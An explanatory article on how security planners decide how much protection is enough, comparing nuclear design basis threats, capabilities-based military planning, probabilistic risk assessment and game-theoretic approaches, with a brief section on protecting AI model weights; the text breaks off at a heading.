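# Design basis threats and capabilities-based planning as alternatives to estimating attack probabilities

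## The problem of deciding how much protection is enough

Security planners protect things such as nuclear reactors, ports, national borders and computer files from people who would steal, damage or misuse them. No budget buys complete protection, so every planner has to decide how much is enough and be able to justify that decision to a regulator or a legislature. In principle, planners should keep spending as long as the next guard or fence prevents more loss than it costs. But the loss prevented depends on how likely an attack is, and for most targets nobody has a good way of measuring that.

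Two of the methods in use do not start from an estimate of the probability of attack. Nuclear regulators write a design basis threat, an official description of the attacker (numbers, skills, weapons, inside help) that a protected facility must be able to defeat. US defence planners tried for a time to use capabilities-based planning, which means choosing, within a budget, forces that would be useful across a wide range of possible enemies and circumstances. Other analysts estimate the likelihood of attack as best they can, or work out what attackers would choose to do from their aims.

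Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes a lexicon of risk terms. DHS (2010) defines a threat as any person, event or action, natural or man-made, with the potential to do harm. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves something open to attack or to a hazard. The lexicon's 2008 edition, reprinted in the book appendix *Appendix E Glossary*, defines a consequence as the effect of an event. In risk calculations, threat means the likelihood that somebody attempts a given attack, vulnerability the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and consequence the size of the loss if it does. The two meanings of "threat" cause a lot of confusion, so "attack probability" is a clearer name for the number.

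### Floods, failures and attackers

People can estimate the probability of floods, storms and earthquakes. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) attributes this to long historical records, a partial understanding of the physics, and standard statistical techniques validated over decades. They can estimate the probability of equipment failures in much the same way, because a large plant has thousands of valves and pumps, which fail often enough to count and for roughly the same reasons from year to year.

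Even for natural disasters, there can be no historical record from which to estimate a probability. The council gives the example of the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California. Fragile levees, most of them built in the late nineteenth century, surround the intakes of an aqueduct that carries 60 per cent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. An earthquake could breach many kilometres of levee and draw in salt water. If it came after the spring melt, water might not flow south again for nine months. Nothing like this has happened, so planners cannot estimate its frequency from past events.

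Terrorism shares that difficulty, and more data would ease it but would not cure the other difficulty, which is that terrorists are adaptive adversaries who observe the defence and change their plans in response. DHS calls this reaction "threat shifting". Attackers may delay, pick a less protected target, bring more resources, or change the weapon or the route. Barriers around one government building may send them to the building next door. Defence still does some good in such cases, since shifting can take up attackers' time and money, expose them, or leave them with a lesser target. But it can also steer them to an attack that is more likely to succeed. Risk estimates can therefore be wrong in either direction. According to the National Research Council, an analysis that ignores switching tends to overstate what a defence achieves, and one that ignores deterrence tends to understate it.

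A record of past attacks can mislead even if it is perfectly accurate. Brown and Cox (2011) illustrate this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* with invented figures for about 2,100 past attacks of two types.

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
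| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender has only the bottom row, concludes that type A is four times as likely to succeed, and strengthens the defence against it. The attackers know who was elite and who was not, and for either group type B works about twice as often. If the stronger defence pushes them from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in data that involve no opponent, such as hospital records. The example leaves open why elite attackers kept choosing the harder option, though cost might explain it. When there is a thinking opponent, the mix in the record reflects the attackers' own decisions about whom to send where, and they can revise those decisions as soon as the defence changes. If attackers learn which attacks the defender's experts rank as most likely and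 avoid those, the ranking itself makes the estimate wrong.

### Where "design basis" comes from

Engineers who design for extreme events can work around uncertainty by choosing one event of a specified size, called the design basis, and building to survive it. *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'* (Farber, 2012) gives the example of a building code that might require a building to stand through a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Its glossary entry *Design-basis phenomena* covers the earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that keep the public safe. Another entry, *Design-basis accident*, applies the same test to a postulated accident.

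The rule that Farber quotes bases the size of the event on the most severe natural phenomena recorded for the site and its region, plus a margin because the records are short and imperfect. Designers have no duty to design for anything larger. Engineers call such events "beyond design basis", a phrase they applied to the accidents at Fukushima in Japan after the 2011 tsunami.

The NRC applied this method to attackers in the late 1970s. *Why a Design Basis Threat?* (Burnett, 1988) gives the regulator's own account. The Commission had concluded that certain sites needed physical security against sabotage and theft, but it knew of no credible threat to nuclear facilities on which to base that security, so it wrote a hypothetical one. It studied the historical record, consulted experts on terrorism, crime and physical security, invited comment on the proposal and compared it with later research.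 The NRC says the resulting description has been part of its regulations since 1979.

Engineers setting a design-basis flood start from the worst flood on record and work out the height of the wall from it. In Burnett's account, by contrast, the attacker's characteristics were ones that, used as the basis for design, "would provide the desired level of protection". Regulators therefore started, at least partly, from how well guarded they thought a reactor ought to be, and chose an attacker to match. This was a sensible way to hold many sites to one standard, but it means that a design basis threat is not a forecast. Attackers, unlike floods, may also learn what a site can defeat and plan for slightly more, or for something the designers left out. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* notes that reactor designers allowed for hurricanes and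 earthquakes, but did not analyse a deliberate strike by a fully fuelled airliner when they set the requirements for today's plants.

### Four answers

A regulator can specify the attacker a site must be able to defeat and leave the site to work out how. Under the US nuclear rule, the published text describes the attacker in general terms, non-public documents hold the detailed figures, and each operator draws up its own defence for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* recommends that governments use the same kind of document and that it cover adversaries' intentions as well as their capabilities. With such a document, the operator knows what to build for and the inspector knows what to test, but the site's safety depends heavily on how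 good the description of the attacker is.

Capabilities-based planning grew out of dissatisfaction with threat-based planning, which sizes forces against a named enemy or a few fixed scenarios. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Davis, of the research organisation RAND, defines it in a way that treats uncertainty as fundamental, "not a mere annoyance to be swept under the rug". Planners are to prepare for many possible challenges instead of one well-defined problem, and a limited budget forces them to choose. They answer the question "How much is enough?" by going back and forth between needs and money, and Davis says the result is "not deductive science". The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) adopted his definition because there was no official one. It attributes the older method's problems more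 to its reliance on single scenarios than to its use of threats.

Some analysts estimate the likelihood of attack anyway, mainly through probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that multiplies the probabilities of chains of events by their consequences. In homeland security it is often simplified to the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Its defenders have a fair point that a probability can express a degree of belief, and the DHS lexicon accepts such estimates even for events that have rarely or never occurred. Somebody with one fence and two sites also has to favour one of them, and a stated estimate at least lets others argue with the choice. However, while the National Research Council found the three-part framework broadly appropriate for organising information, it judged none of DHS's risk methods, apart from those for natural disasters, adequate yet for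 supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability.

Game theorists replace the estimate with a model of the attacker's choice, which can greatly change how money should be spent. Suppose two depots would each lose $10 million if struck, and each dollar of a $6 million budget reduces the loss at the depot where it is spent by a dollar. If the danger is a storm that hits the first depot nine times out of ten and the second otherwise, all the money should go to the first. The expected loss is then $4.6 million, against $7 million if the depots share the money equally. If the danger is a person who can see the defences and wants to do the most damage, the concentrated plan loses $10 million at the bare depot, and the equal split loses $7 million. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, prove a general version of this for simple linear cases.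 They show that resources should be concentrated where they have the most effect when the threat is random, but spread to protect the most vulnerable sites when the opponent is strategic. Insurers had met the same problem earlier. Barely a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the magazine CFO, Gordon Woo, who had just built a terrorism model for the firm Risk Management Solutions, declared the approach used for natural catastrophes "simply not up to the challenge". The weakness of the game-theoretic approach is that somebody has to assume what the attacker wants and knows.

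### Whose capabilities?

In this field, "capabilities" can mean the attacker's or the defender's, and the two are easily confused. A design basis threat specifies the attacker's capabilities, which stay fixed while the site devises a defence. In capabilities-based planning, the planner decides what capabilities the defender's forces should have against a range of possible attackers.

In one example, Davis considers how to halt an armoured invasion within 100 km. He varies the enemy's speed (35 or 70 km a day), the number of armoured vehicles to destroy (1,000 or 3,000), and how long enemy air defences hold off US aircraft (one day or five). For each case he asks how many aircraft and missiles, of what effectiveness, would meet the goal. The results show when a given force succeeds, and in the harsher cases it often fails. A nuclear operator has the narrower task of showing that the site defeats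 the attacker described in the regulation. In that respect a design basis threat looks rather like the fixed scenario that Davis wanted planners to abandon, and someone could consistently favour either method and reject the other.

Design basis threats and capabilities-based planning are alike only in that neither starts from the probability that a particular attack will happen. Both still take some account of likelihood. Burnett describes NRC staff who monitored the threat environment daily to check that their hypothetical attacker was still reasonable, and Davis's monograph has a section on the need to address probabilities.

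### Model weights and misuse

All four answers took shape around reactors, infrastructure and armies. Artificial intelligence raises the same question in two forms.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Stolen nuclear material is missing from where it was kept, and the police may recover it, but copying weights leaves the original in place, perhaps without a trace, and the thief can make more copies that nobody can recover. The developer also loses the ability to refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, which it had when the model ran on its own machines. RAND has proposed security levels for weights, each meant to stop a stated class of attacker, which is similar to a design basis threat.

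People can misuse an AI system without stealing it. They often use an ordinary account to do harm, for instance to break into a computer network or to get help with making a weapon. The developer cannot keep them all out, because its business depends on giving people access. Deciding how much protection is enough then means deciding how skilled and persistent a user the safeguards must stop. These users are adaptive adversaries who can adapt especially quickly, since someone whose request fails can reword it and try again within seconds.

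### Where the positions part

Specifying an attacker of a certain size arguably still involves a judgement about likelihood, though one that is harder to see, because it implies that a larger attacker is too unlikely to justify the cost of defending against it. Supporters of the approach reply that a regulator can defend a choice of attacker in public more honestly than a probability with no evidence behind it. Mock attacks provide some evidence of whether sites built to such a specification would withstand an attack.

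People disagree about whether the official description of the attacker should be secret, because attackers can plan around a published description but outsiders cannot judge whether a secret one requires enough protection. Governments also tend to hold the intelligence about attackers while private companies run many of the sites, so the people who must build the defence may not know what the description is based on. The worst flood on record stays a useful guide for decades, but a cheap new weapon or a new AI model can make the description of an attacker outdated much sooner, and it is unclear whether regulators can revise it fast enough.

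## Specify the attacker and require the site to stop it

The NRC describes an attacker in 10 CFR 73.1, and the operator of an American nuclear power plant must be able to defeat that attacker with "high assurance". The operator does not have to work out who might attack the plant. Regulators favour this arrangement because nobody can inspect a site for safety against attack in general.

### The attacker in the regulation

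The regulation contains two design basis threats. The first covers radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation. It applies to power reactors and to the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material. The second covers theft or diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in quantities that matter for weapons. Generally only the fuel plants have to guard against it, because the spent fuel at reactors is so bulky, hot and radioactive that it makes a poor target for thieves.

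The attackers may use force, stealth or deception, and may stage a diversion. The NRC notice *Design Basis Threat* (2007) introduced new wording and compares it with the old text clause by clause. The changes for sabotage were as follows:

| Attribute | Before 2007 | From 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and formation | "Several persons" | One group at one entry point, several groups at several, groups and individuals together, or individuals at separate points |
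| Skill and commitment | Well trained, including military training, and dedicated | The same, plus willing to kill or die, and able to identify the equipment they need to reach |
| Inside help | May include one knowledgeable person, active or passive | Active or passive knowledgeable help, with no number |
| Weapons | Up to and including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy | Including such weapons |
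| Carried equipment | Incapacitating agents and explosives | Unchanged |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Insider acting alone | An insider, including an employee in any position | "An internal threat" |
| Vehicle bomb | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Any land vehicle, perhaps timed with an assault |
| Boat bomb | None | Yes, perhaps timed with an assault |
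| Cyber attack | None | Yes |

Small changes of wording had large effects. The 2005 draft described attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams". Some commenters objected that the word "or" let an operator prepare for a single team and ignore the other formations. Without conceding the point, the NRC rewrote the clause so that the attackers can operate in "each" of the four formations. A plan that can stop only one large group, or only several small ones, now fails. The NRC also removed limits by cutting "up to and" from the weapons clause and "individual" from the clause on inside help, saying it wanted flexibility in both cases.

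An insider can help passively, such as by passing on information, or actively, such as by opening a gate, disabling alarms or joining the assault. A cyber attacker can exploit weaknesses in the site's computers to alter or destroy data and code, lock out users, or stop the equipment the computers control.

The theft threat now has almost the same public text as the sabotage threat. Before 2007 it was stricter in some ways. It already included thieves operating as two or more teams, and a separate clause covered a conspiracy among insiders who might carry false documents or substitute material. In 2005 the NRC let Duke Energy test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, at its Catawba power plant. The plutonium technically made the theft threat apply, but each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and held less than 6 per cent plutonium by weight,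 so the NRC exempted the company from several of the usual requirements.

The public text of the regulation does not give the number of attackers, the bomb size or a full list of weapons. The NRC keeps those details in non-public adversary characteristics documents, and it can update them without amending the regulation as long as they stay within its wording.

### How events changed it

The first version, in the 1979 rules, did not include vehicles for saboteurs. In February 1993 an intruder drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building, and less than three weeks later terrorists exploded a truck bomb beneath the World Trade Center in New York. In 1994 the NRC added a four-wheel-drive vehicle to the sabotage threat, both as transport for the attackers and as a bomb.

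After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC reviewed its requirements again. It consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, and on 29 April 2003 it ordered power reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants to defend against a stronger threat. In an announcement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the NRC described this as the largest threat that a regulated private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against under existing law. Operators had to rewrite their security plans. They added patrols, guard posts and barriers, checked vehicles further from the buildings, and screened staff more thoroughly.

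Those orders applied only to existing licence-holders. To cover future plants as well, the NRC needed a regulation, and in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Congress told it to write one. Congress also listed 12 factors that the NRC had to consider:

1. the events of 11 September 2001
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
3. attacks by several coordinated teams with many members
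4. help from several employees
5. suicide attacks
6. attacks by water and by air
7. large explosives and other modern weapons
8. attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the site
9. fires, especially long ones
10. attacks on shipments of spent fuel
11. emergency planning around the sites
12. theft of nuclear material

Congress did not require every factor to appear in the regulation, and several do not. The NRC included multiple groups, suicidal attackers, knowledgeable insiders, boats and, after public comment, cyber attack. It left out fire, reasoning that a fire is a result of an attack rather than a characteristic of the attacker. It dealt with fuel shipments and emergency planning through other measures. It also left out attack from the air, even though most of the 919 public comments asked for protection against aircraft.

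The final rule took effect on 18 April 2007. For existing plants, it mostly put into the regulations what the 2003 orders already required. Some of it was older, since the NRC said its design basis threats had always assumed attackers willing to die. The public text can therefore lag well behind what operators have to do. After 11 September 2001, the NRC took 19 months to issue the orders and more than five years to finish the rule.

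NRC staff decided how many attackers to assume by comparing group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones, and checking whether the long-term pattern had changed. They also studied the much smaller number of attacks on guarded sites, along with terrorists' training manuals. Staff work from tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, rather than from the worst imaginable attack, because there is no limit to what people can imagine. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies review the result.

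### How a government writes one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a general procedure in 2021 as No. 10-G (Rev. 1) in its Nuclear Security Series. Governments are not required to follow it. Its five steps are to assign responsibilities, assess the national threat, write the description of the attacker, use that description in regulation, and keep it up to date.

The government decides which agency leads each part. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces, customs and the nuclear regulator contribute, as do operators, who know the local conditions and can say what a proposed measure would cost. For the threat assessment, these agencies gather information from many sources, discard what is not credible, and describe each possible adversary under 20 headings, such as motivation, numbers, weapons, funding, computer skills and local sympathisers. They also describe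 how likely each adversary's possible actions are. The IAEA warns that defences designed only for known threats may fail against future ones, so it asks for credible capabilities to be included even if nobody has yet demonstrated them.

The agency that leads the third step turns this assessment into a design basis threat through five tasks. For example, a country's assessment might list an armed separatist group of 12, a four-person smuggling gang, a group of unarmed protesters and a skilled hacking group.

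Officials first screen the possible attackers. They drop the protesters if the protesters could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences, but they may not drop anyone on the grounds that the existing fence would stop them. If they did, the design basis threat would include nobody the fence was needed to stop, and an operator could use that to justify removing the fence. Officials may also drop a capable group that has no motive, though the IAEA urges caution.

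Next they sort the remaining adversaries into types and combine their attributes, but only in ways that could realistically occur. They should not give the 12 separatists the hackers' software and the smugglers' contacts inside the plant unless there is reason to think the groups would work together.

The third task is to adjust the result for policy. Officials may make the assumed attacker stronger to allow for poor intelligence or future change, or weaker because the extra protection would cost society more than it is worth. American law differs from this IAEA advice. When several commenters suspected that cost had shaped the American design basis threat, the NRC replied that it may not legally consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate, though it may when working out some details of how operators comply.

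The fourth task is to tailor the attacker to the facility, for instance by adding boats for a site on the coast. Finally, officials take comments from other agencies and affected parties, and the lead agency decides what the design basis threat includes.

For less dangerous material, a government can write a representative threat statement instead of a design basis threat. Officials follow similar steps with less rigour and do not tailor the attacker to particular sites. The regulator then works out the necessary locks, alarms and procedures, and need not tell operators anything about the threat. With a design basis threat, operators design the defences. This takes more skill and money from both the regulator and operators, so the IAEA recommends it mainly for the most sensitive nuclear material and for plants where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. The IAEA also suggests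 considering one for lesser targets when a known adversary intends to attack, when a highly capable adversary's intentions are unclear, or when the threat assessment is too uncertain.

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months. A serious attack anywhere, a change in the law or a new use of the site can trigger a review sooner, and agencies and operators can also ask for one. Since a full revision takes time, governments can agree in advance on extra measures for operators to take whenever the official threat level rises. For a new plant, a government may choose a stronger attacker than the current assessment supports, because upgrading a finished building can cost more than including the protection during construction.

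### Designing and scoring a site

Security engineers start from a risk equation that Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, sets out as follows:

**risk = attack probability × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence**

System effectiveness is the chance that the defence stops the attackers, so the middle term is the chance that they succeed. Suppose that a defence stops them 72 per cent of the time and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is $28 million a year. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $280,000. An analyst could justify a large guard force with the first figure and hardly any guards with the second, and the historical record is too thin to show which attack probability is right.

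Engineers therefore usually assume that the attack happens, setting its probability to 1, and calculate the conditional risk, here $2.8 billion. *Integrated PE Tool (IPET)* (Roehrig, Snell and Bhardwaj, 2007), also from Sandia, leaves out the consequence as well and defines conditional risk as 1 minus system effectiveness, here 0.28.

There are good reasons to calculate risk as if the attack will happen, besides not knowing how likely it is. The regulator has already decided which attacker the site must defeat, so the operator gains nothing by arguing that the attacker will probably not come. When an engineer compares two defences against the same attack on the same building, the attack probability multiplies both results equally, so it does not affect which is better unless one deters more attackers. If attacks are rare partly because guards deter them, their rarity is not a good reason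 to remove the guards. The drawback is that this conditional risk cannot show whether a reactor deserves more money than a dam, because attackers may be much more interested in one than the other.

System effectiveness is the chance of interrupting the attackers multiplied by the chance of then defeating them, which engineers call neutralisation. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines interruption as the response force arriving before the attackers finish their task. Bennett (1977) described the original method in *EASI*, and an analyst could run it on a programmable pocket calculator.

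An alarm helps only if the guards can still get there in time. Suppose attackers have to pass a fence, a door and a vault, each with a sensor.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay remaining afterwards | In time if guards need 120 seconds? | In time if guards need 180 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 240 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Door | 0.8 | 150 seconds | Yes | No |
| Vault | 0.9 | 60 seconds | No | No |

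If the guards need 120 seconds to arrive, only the fence and door alarms come early enough. The fence sensor misses the attackers half the time and the door sensor one time in five, so the chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the chance of interruption is 0.90. If the guards then win 80 per cent of the fights, system effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they need 180 seconds, the door alarm also comes too late, so with the same sensors the chance of interruption falls to 0.50 and system effectiveness to 0.40.

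The same arithmetic shows where to spend money. A perfect sensor on the vault would change nothing in either case. If the guards need 120 seconds, raising the fence sensor's detection probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.78. An inner container that takes the attackers another 70 seconds to open would lift it to 0.79, because the vault alarm would then come in time. Guards who won 90 per cent of their fights would lift it to 0.81. If the guards need 180 seconds, the better fence sensor would raise effectiveness from 0.40 to 0.72. The inner container would do the same by making the door alarm useful again, but guards who won 90 per cent of their fights would raise effectiveness only to 0.45.

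Real analyses are more complicated than this example. Sandia (2005) describes a site as layers around a target, each with its own detection chance and delay, and points out that a sensor has to work and its signal has to reach the central alarm station before anyone can respond. *EASI Model*, an appendix to a standard textbook on physical protection, multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of communication. If each alarm in the example reached the guards only 95 per cent of the time, effectiveness would fall from 0.72 to 0.70. The method also uses the probability that guards arrive in time, whereas the table gives only a yes or no. The example also assumes that the sensors fail independently, which would be wrong if an insider could switch off both.

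Each attribute of the specified attacker affects one of these numbers. If the attackers have explosives that cut the last stage from 60 seconds to 20, only 110 seconds remain after the door. Guards who need 120 seconds then arrive too late if the door alarm is their first warning, and effectiveness drops to 0.40. Inside help can lower the detection chances. Extra attackers or better weapons mainly lower the guards' chance of winning. If that chance fell from 0.8 to 0.5, effectiveness would be 0.45. Operators therefore need the detailed figures as well as the public description.

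Attackers can also choose their route, so an engineer calculates the effectiveness of the defences on each plausible path and judges the site by the lowest figure. Roehrig and colleagues note that analysts historically looked for the path with the lowest chance of interruption, although they should look for the one with the lowest overall effectiveness. Suppose a second path has a higher chance of interruption, 0.95, but crosses ground where the guards win only 60 per cent of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.57, against 0.72 on the first path, so an analyst who looked only at interruption would strengthen the wrong one. Engineers use combat simulations to estimate the guards' chance of winning, and mock attacks as a further check.

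American regulators still use the 73.1 attacker for new types of reactor. *Performance-Based Physical Security Framework* (Chwasz, 2026) describes licensing rules that the NRC published on 30 March 2026. Under one option, a plant is exempt from most security requirements if its operator can show that, even without guards, alarms or other active measures, attackers could not destroy a set of equipment whose loss would cause a serious release. Other plants that choose this option must still protect against the design basis threat. An operator can therefore meet the requirement by making the plant harder to sabotage, as well as by hiring guards.

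### What regulators claim for the method

The first advantage is that others can test whether the operator has done its duty. An inspector can compare the security plan with the specified attacker, time the guards' response, and watch them face a mock assault. This gives the operator and the inspector measurable things to argue about, but the test is limited because its inputs are themselves estimates and section 73.1 does not put a figure on "high assurance". In the example above, a defence with an effectiveness of 0.72 would still lose to the specified attacker more than one time in four.

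The method also treats similar sites alike. One commenter on the 2007 rule wanted each plant to have its own threat, based on its location and the surrounding population. The NRC refused, saying operators should address local conditions in their security plans. It also declined to set a separate threat for new plants, so a company cannot plan for a weaker attacker on the grounds that its reactor is remote or modern. Regulators can still exempt less dangerous sites. Research reactors do not have to defend against either of the two threats, because the NRC considers the risk from them relatively low.

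Operators can also design, hire and train without forecasting whether or when an attack will come, and a decade without attacks does not justify cutting back. The regulator still has to study trends in terrorism when it specifies the attacker.

The last claim is that the method separates the operator's duties from the state's. The IAEA tells governments to choose a level of adversary capability above which the state has the main responsibility, and to keep the design basis threat below it. American regulators drew a similar line before the first design basis threat. A 1967 rule, made when people worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, exempts plants from defending against enemies of the United States. The design basis threat instead depends only on what attackers can do, not on who they are or who sent them.

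The NRC set its limit at the largest attacker that private guards could reasonably defeat, so it left out attack from the air. Shooting down an airliner would take missiles that only the armed forces should have, and somebody would have to identify the aircraft and get permission to fire within minutes, with people living nearby. Operators do have to prepare to limit the damage after a crash. The limit depends on what private guards can do, and the NRC said it might assume a stronger attacker if guards gained better weapons.

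In practice, the line between the operator's responsibility and the government's is less sharp than its supporters suggest. When commenters asked the NRC to state exactly where it falls, the NRC answered that a set boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It wanted police and federal agencies to help even with attacks that an operator should be able to defeat alone, and it expected guards to keep fighting attackers stronger than any they had prepared for, though with less and less effect.

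## Plan for a range of capabilities instead of a named enemy

For most of the Cold War, American defence planners worked rather like nuclear regulators using a design basis threat. They took one very strong enemy, the Soviet Union, wrote one or two detailed scenarios for war against it, and sized the armed forces to fight those wars. Davis calls this the bounding-threat method and traces it to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. These "point scenarios" specified the enemy, the days of warning, the units on each side and each unit's arrival date.

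Successive secretaries knew that real wars would look different. They accepted the shortcut because the Soviet Union could threaten the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and a force that could cope with all of that could probably cope with a lesser enemy. The shortcut lost its justification when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but planners continued to plan against named enemies.

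### Two wars at once

In 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's first Defense Secretary, replaced the Soviet scenario with two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, that US forces had to be able to fight at nearly the same time. Colin Powell, then the most senior US officer, had suggested generic wars in 1990, one to the east and one to the west, but Aspin thought that too abstract. In his review, Aspin warned against reading too much into the particular scenarios, but most planners did so anyway.

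Later in the 1990s, planners assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than either country seemed likely to have. Davis agrees that the United States needed a large force, but he thinks the reason was its many obligations around the world. If so, planners were partly fitting the enemy to the force they wanted, much as American nuclear regulators had chosen a hypothetical attacker to match the protection they wanted.

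Davis argues that no single scenario can be the worst in every respect, though people often defended the fixed scenarios as worst cases. An enemy who gathers a huge army is usually noticed, so a scenario with such an army tends to include plenty of warning. A scenario set in a familiar place tends to include well-stocked bases. A force sized for such a war could still fail against a smaller enemy who attacked by surprise somewhere with no bases. In studies for the Pentagon in the 1990s, Davis and his colleagues found that an extra division or air wing affected the outcome less than what US forces could do in the first days, and the standard scenarios had obscured this.

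### The space of scenarios

Capabilities-based planning is Davis's alternative to point scenarios. In this approach, a capability is the ability to carry out a mission, such as halting an invasion, and not the aircraft or tanks used to do it.

Planners start by listing conflicts that might occur. One list for forces sent abroad has 15 entries, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, intervention in "the next Kosovo" and an attack on Latin American drug lords. The list helps planners imagine more possibilities, but it is not much use for analysis, because a war with any one of these enemies could go in many ways.

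For each conflict, planners vary details such as the allies, the warning time, each side's aims and strategy, the size of the forces, how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and technical assumptions like weapon accuracy. They also vary the definition of success, since halting an army early is much harder than halting it eventually. Davis calls all the possible combinations the scenario space. A dozen assumptions with three settings each give more than half a million cases, so he recommends exploring the space with simple models that run in moments, and using detailed simulations, war games and historical evidence to check that the simple models have not left out something important.

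For example, Davis wants to halt an armoured invasion within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. The defenders rely on "shooters", his term for forces equivalent to one F-16 fighter. Shooters can attack only once the invader's air defences are out of action. Suppose 100 shooters are in place on the first day, 12 more arrive each day, and each destroys four armoured vehicles a day. If the air defences last one day and the invaders stop after losing 1,000 vehicles, the shooters need about two more days to stop them. By then, an army advancing at 35 km a day has covered about 105 km, just over the 100 km limit.

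The table repeats the calculation for harsher circumstances and for a stronger force of 200 shooters that each destroy eight vehicles a day. The arithmetic is simpler than Davis's model but roughly matches his result in the easiest case.

| Invading army | Air defences last | Halted by the basic force after | Halted by the stronger force after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 km a day, 1,000 vehicles to destroy | 1 day | 105 km | 55 km |
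| 35 km a day, 3,000 vehicles to destroy | 1 day | 220 km | 95 km |
| 70 km a day, 1,000 vehicles to destroy | 1 day | 210 km | 110 km |
| 35 km a day, 1,000 vehicles to destroy | 5 days | 225 km | 190 km |
| 70 km a day, 3,000 vehicles to destroy | 5 days | 635 km | 450 km |

The stronger force starts with four times the killing power. That is enough to halt a large, slow army in time, though it narrowly fails against a small, fast one. It helps little if the air defences hold for five days, because even a slow army then advances 175 km before anyone fires at it. A planner who looked at the whole table, and not only at the large, slow army, would want ways to slow the enemy and to get past the air defences on the first day, as well as more aircraft and better bombs. Davis similarly recommends small smart bombs, weapons that aircraft can fire from beyond the reach of air defences, strikes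 on choke points, and a joint headquarters set up before the war begins.

He judges new kinds of force the same way. For a proposed rapid-intervention force, he asks how many more combinations of enemy strength and late deployment it could handle, and pays little attention to how many kilometres it would save in a standard war.

### Choosing within a budget

No force can cover every possible scenario, and money spent on stopping tanks is not available for pay, spare parts or research. Davis handles such choices with a scorecard on which officials score each proposal from 0 to 10 in four categories. The existing force scores 5 in each. In his example, the categories are two classes of war (with weights of one third and one sixth), managing the force (a quarter), and reassuring allies and deterring enemies (a quarter). All the scores and costs are invented. The last column is not in his original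 table.

| Proposal | Cost ($ billion) | Weighted score | Score divided by cost | Gain over existing force divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smart bombs | 0.05 | 6.2 | 123 | 23.3 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 0.25 | 6.8 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 0.30 | 7.1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 0.60 | 6.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
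| Command and surveillance package 2 | 2.00 | 7.0 | 4 | 1.0 |

Davis divides each proposal's total score by its cost, which credits every proposal with the five points that the existing force already earns. Counting only the gain leaves his order unchanged, but the headquarters and the brigades nearly tie. If officials swapped the weights of the two classes of war, the brigades would move ahead of the headquarters, by 8.1 to 7.0. The bombs would still come first by a wide margin, and the last three proposals would keep their order. The extra fighters cost as much as the top three proposals together.

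To find results that hold up in this way, Davis would run the scorecard under about three sets of priorities that sensible officials hold, and fund whatever does well under all of them. He does not claim that the method is rigorous, since people have to supply the scores and weights. In his experience, its main use is making it "embarrassing" to keep neglecting something cheap and useful that no part of the organisation champions, such as spare parts for transport aircraft.

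The forces should consist of building blocks that commanders can combine quickly for a war nobody foresaw. This is more expensive than it sounds. For example, the Army saved money by keeping much of its brigades' support at the division level, so sending one brigade abroad could nearly incapacitate the rest of its division.

Davis's best evidence for the approach is a study of the Persian Gulf that he led at the Pentagon in 1979. It led to ships loaded with equipment for three Marine brigades, faster sealift, and a new headquarters that became US Central Command. The study used particular wars only as examples. The example in 1979 was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners switched to defending Iran, and they returned to Iraq about a decade later. The ships and the headquarters were useful for each of these examples, and American forces relied on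 them in the 1991 war over Kuwait. It is a good case, but Davis is describing his own work, and someone who prefers to plan against a named enemy could point out that the study's original example was the war that happened.

### Adoption

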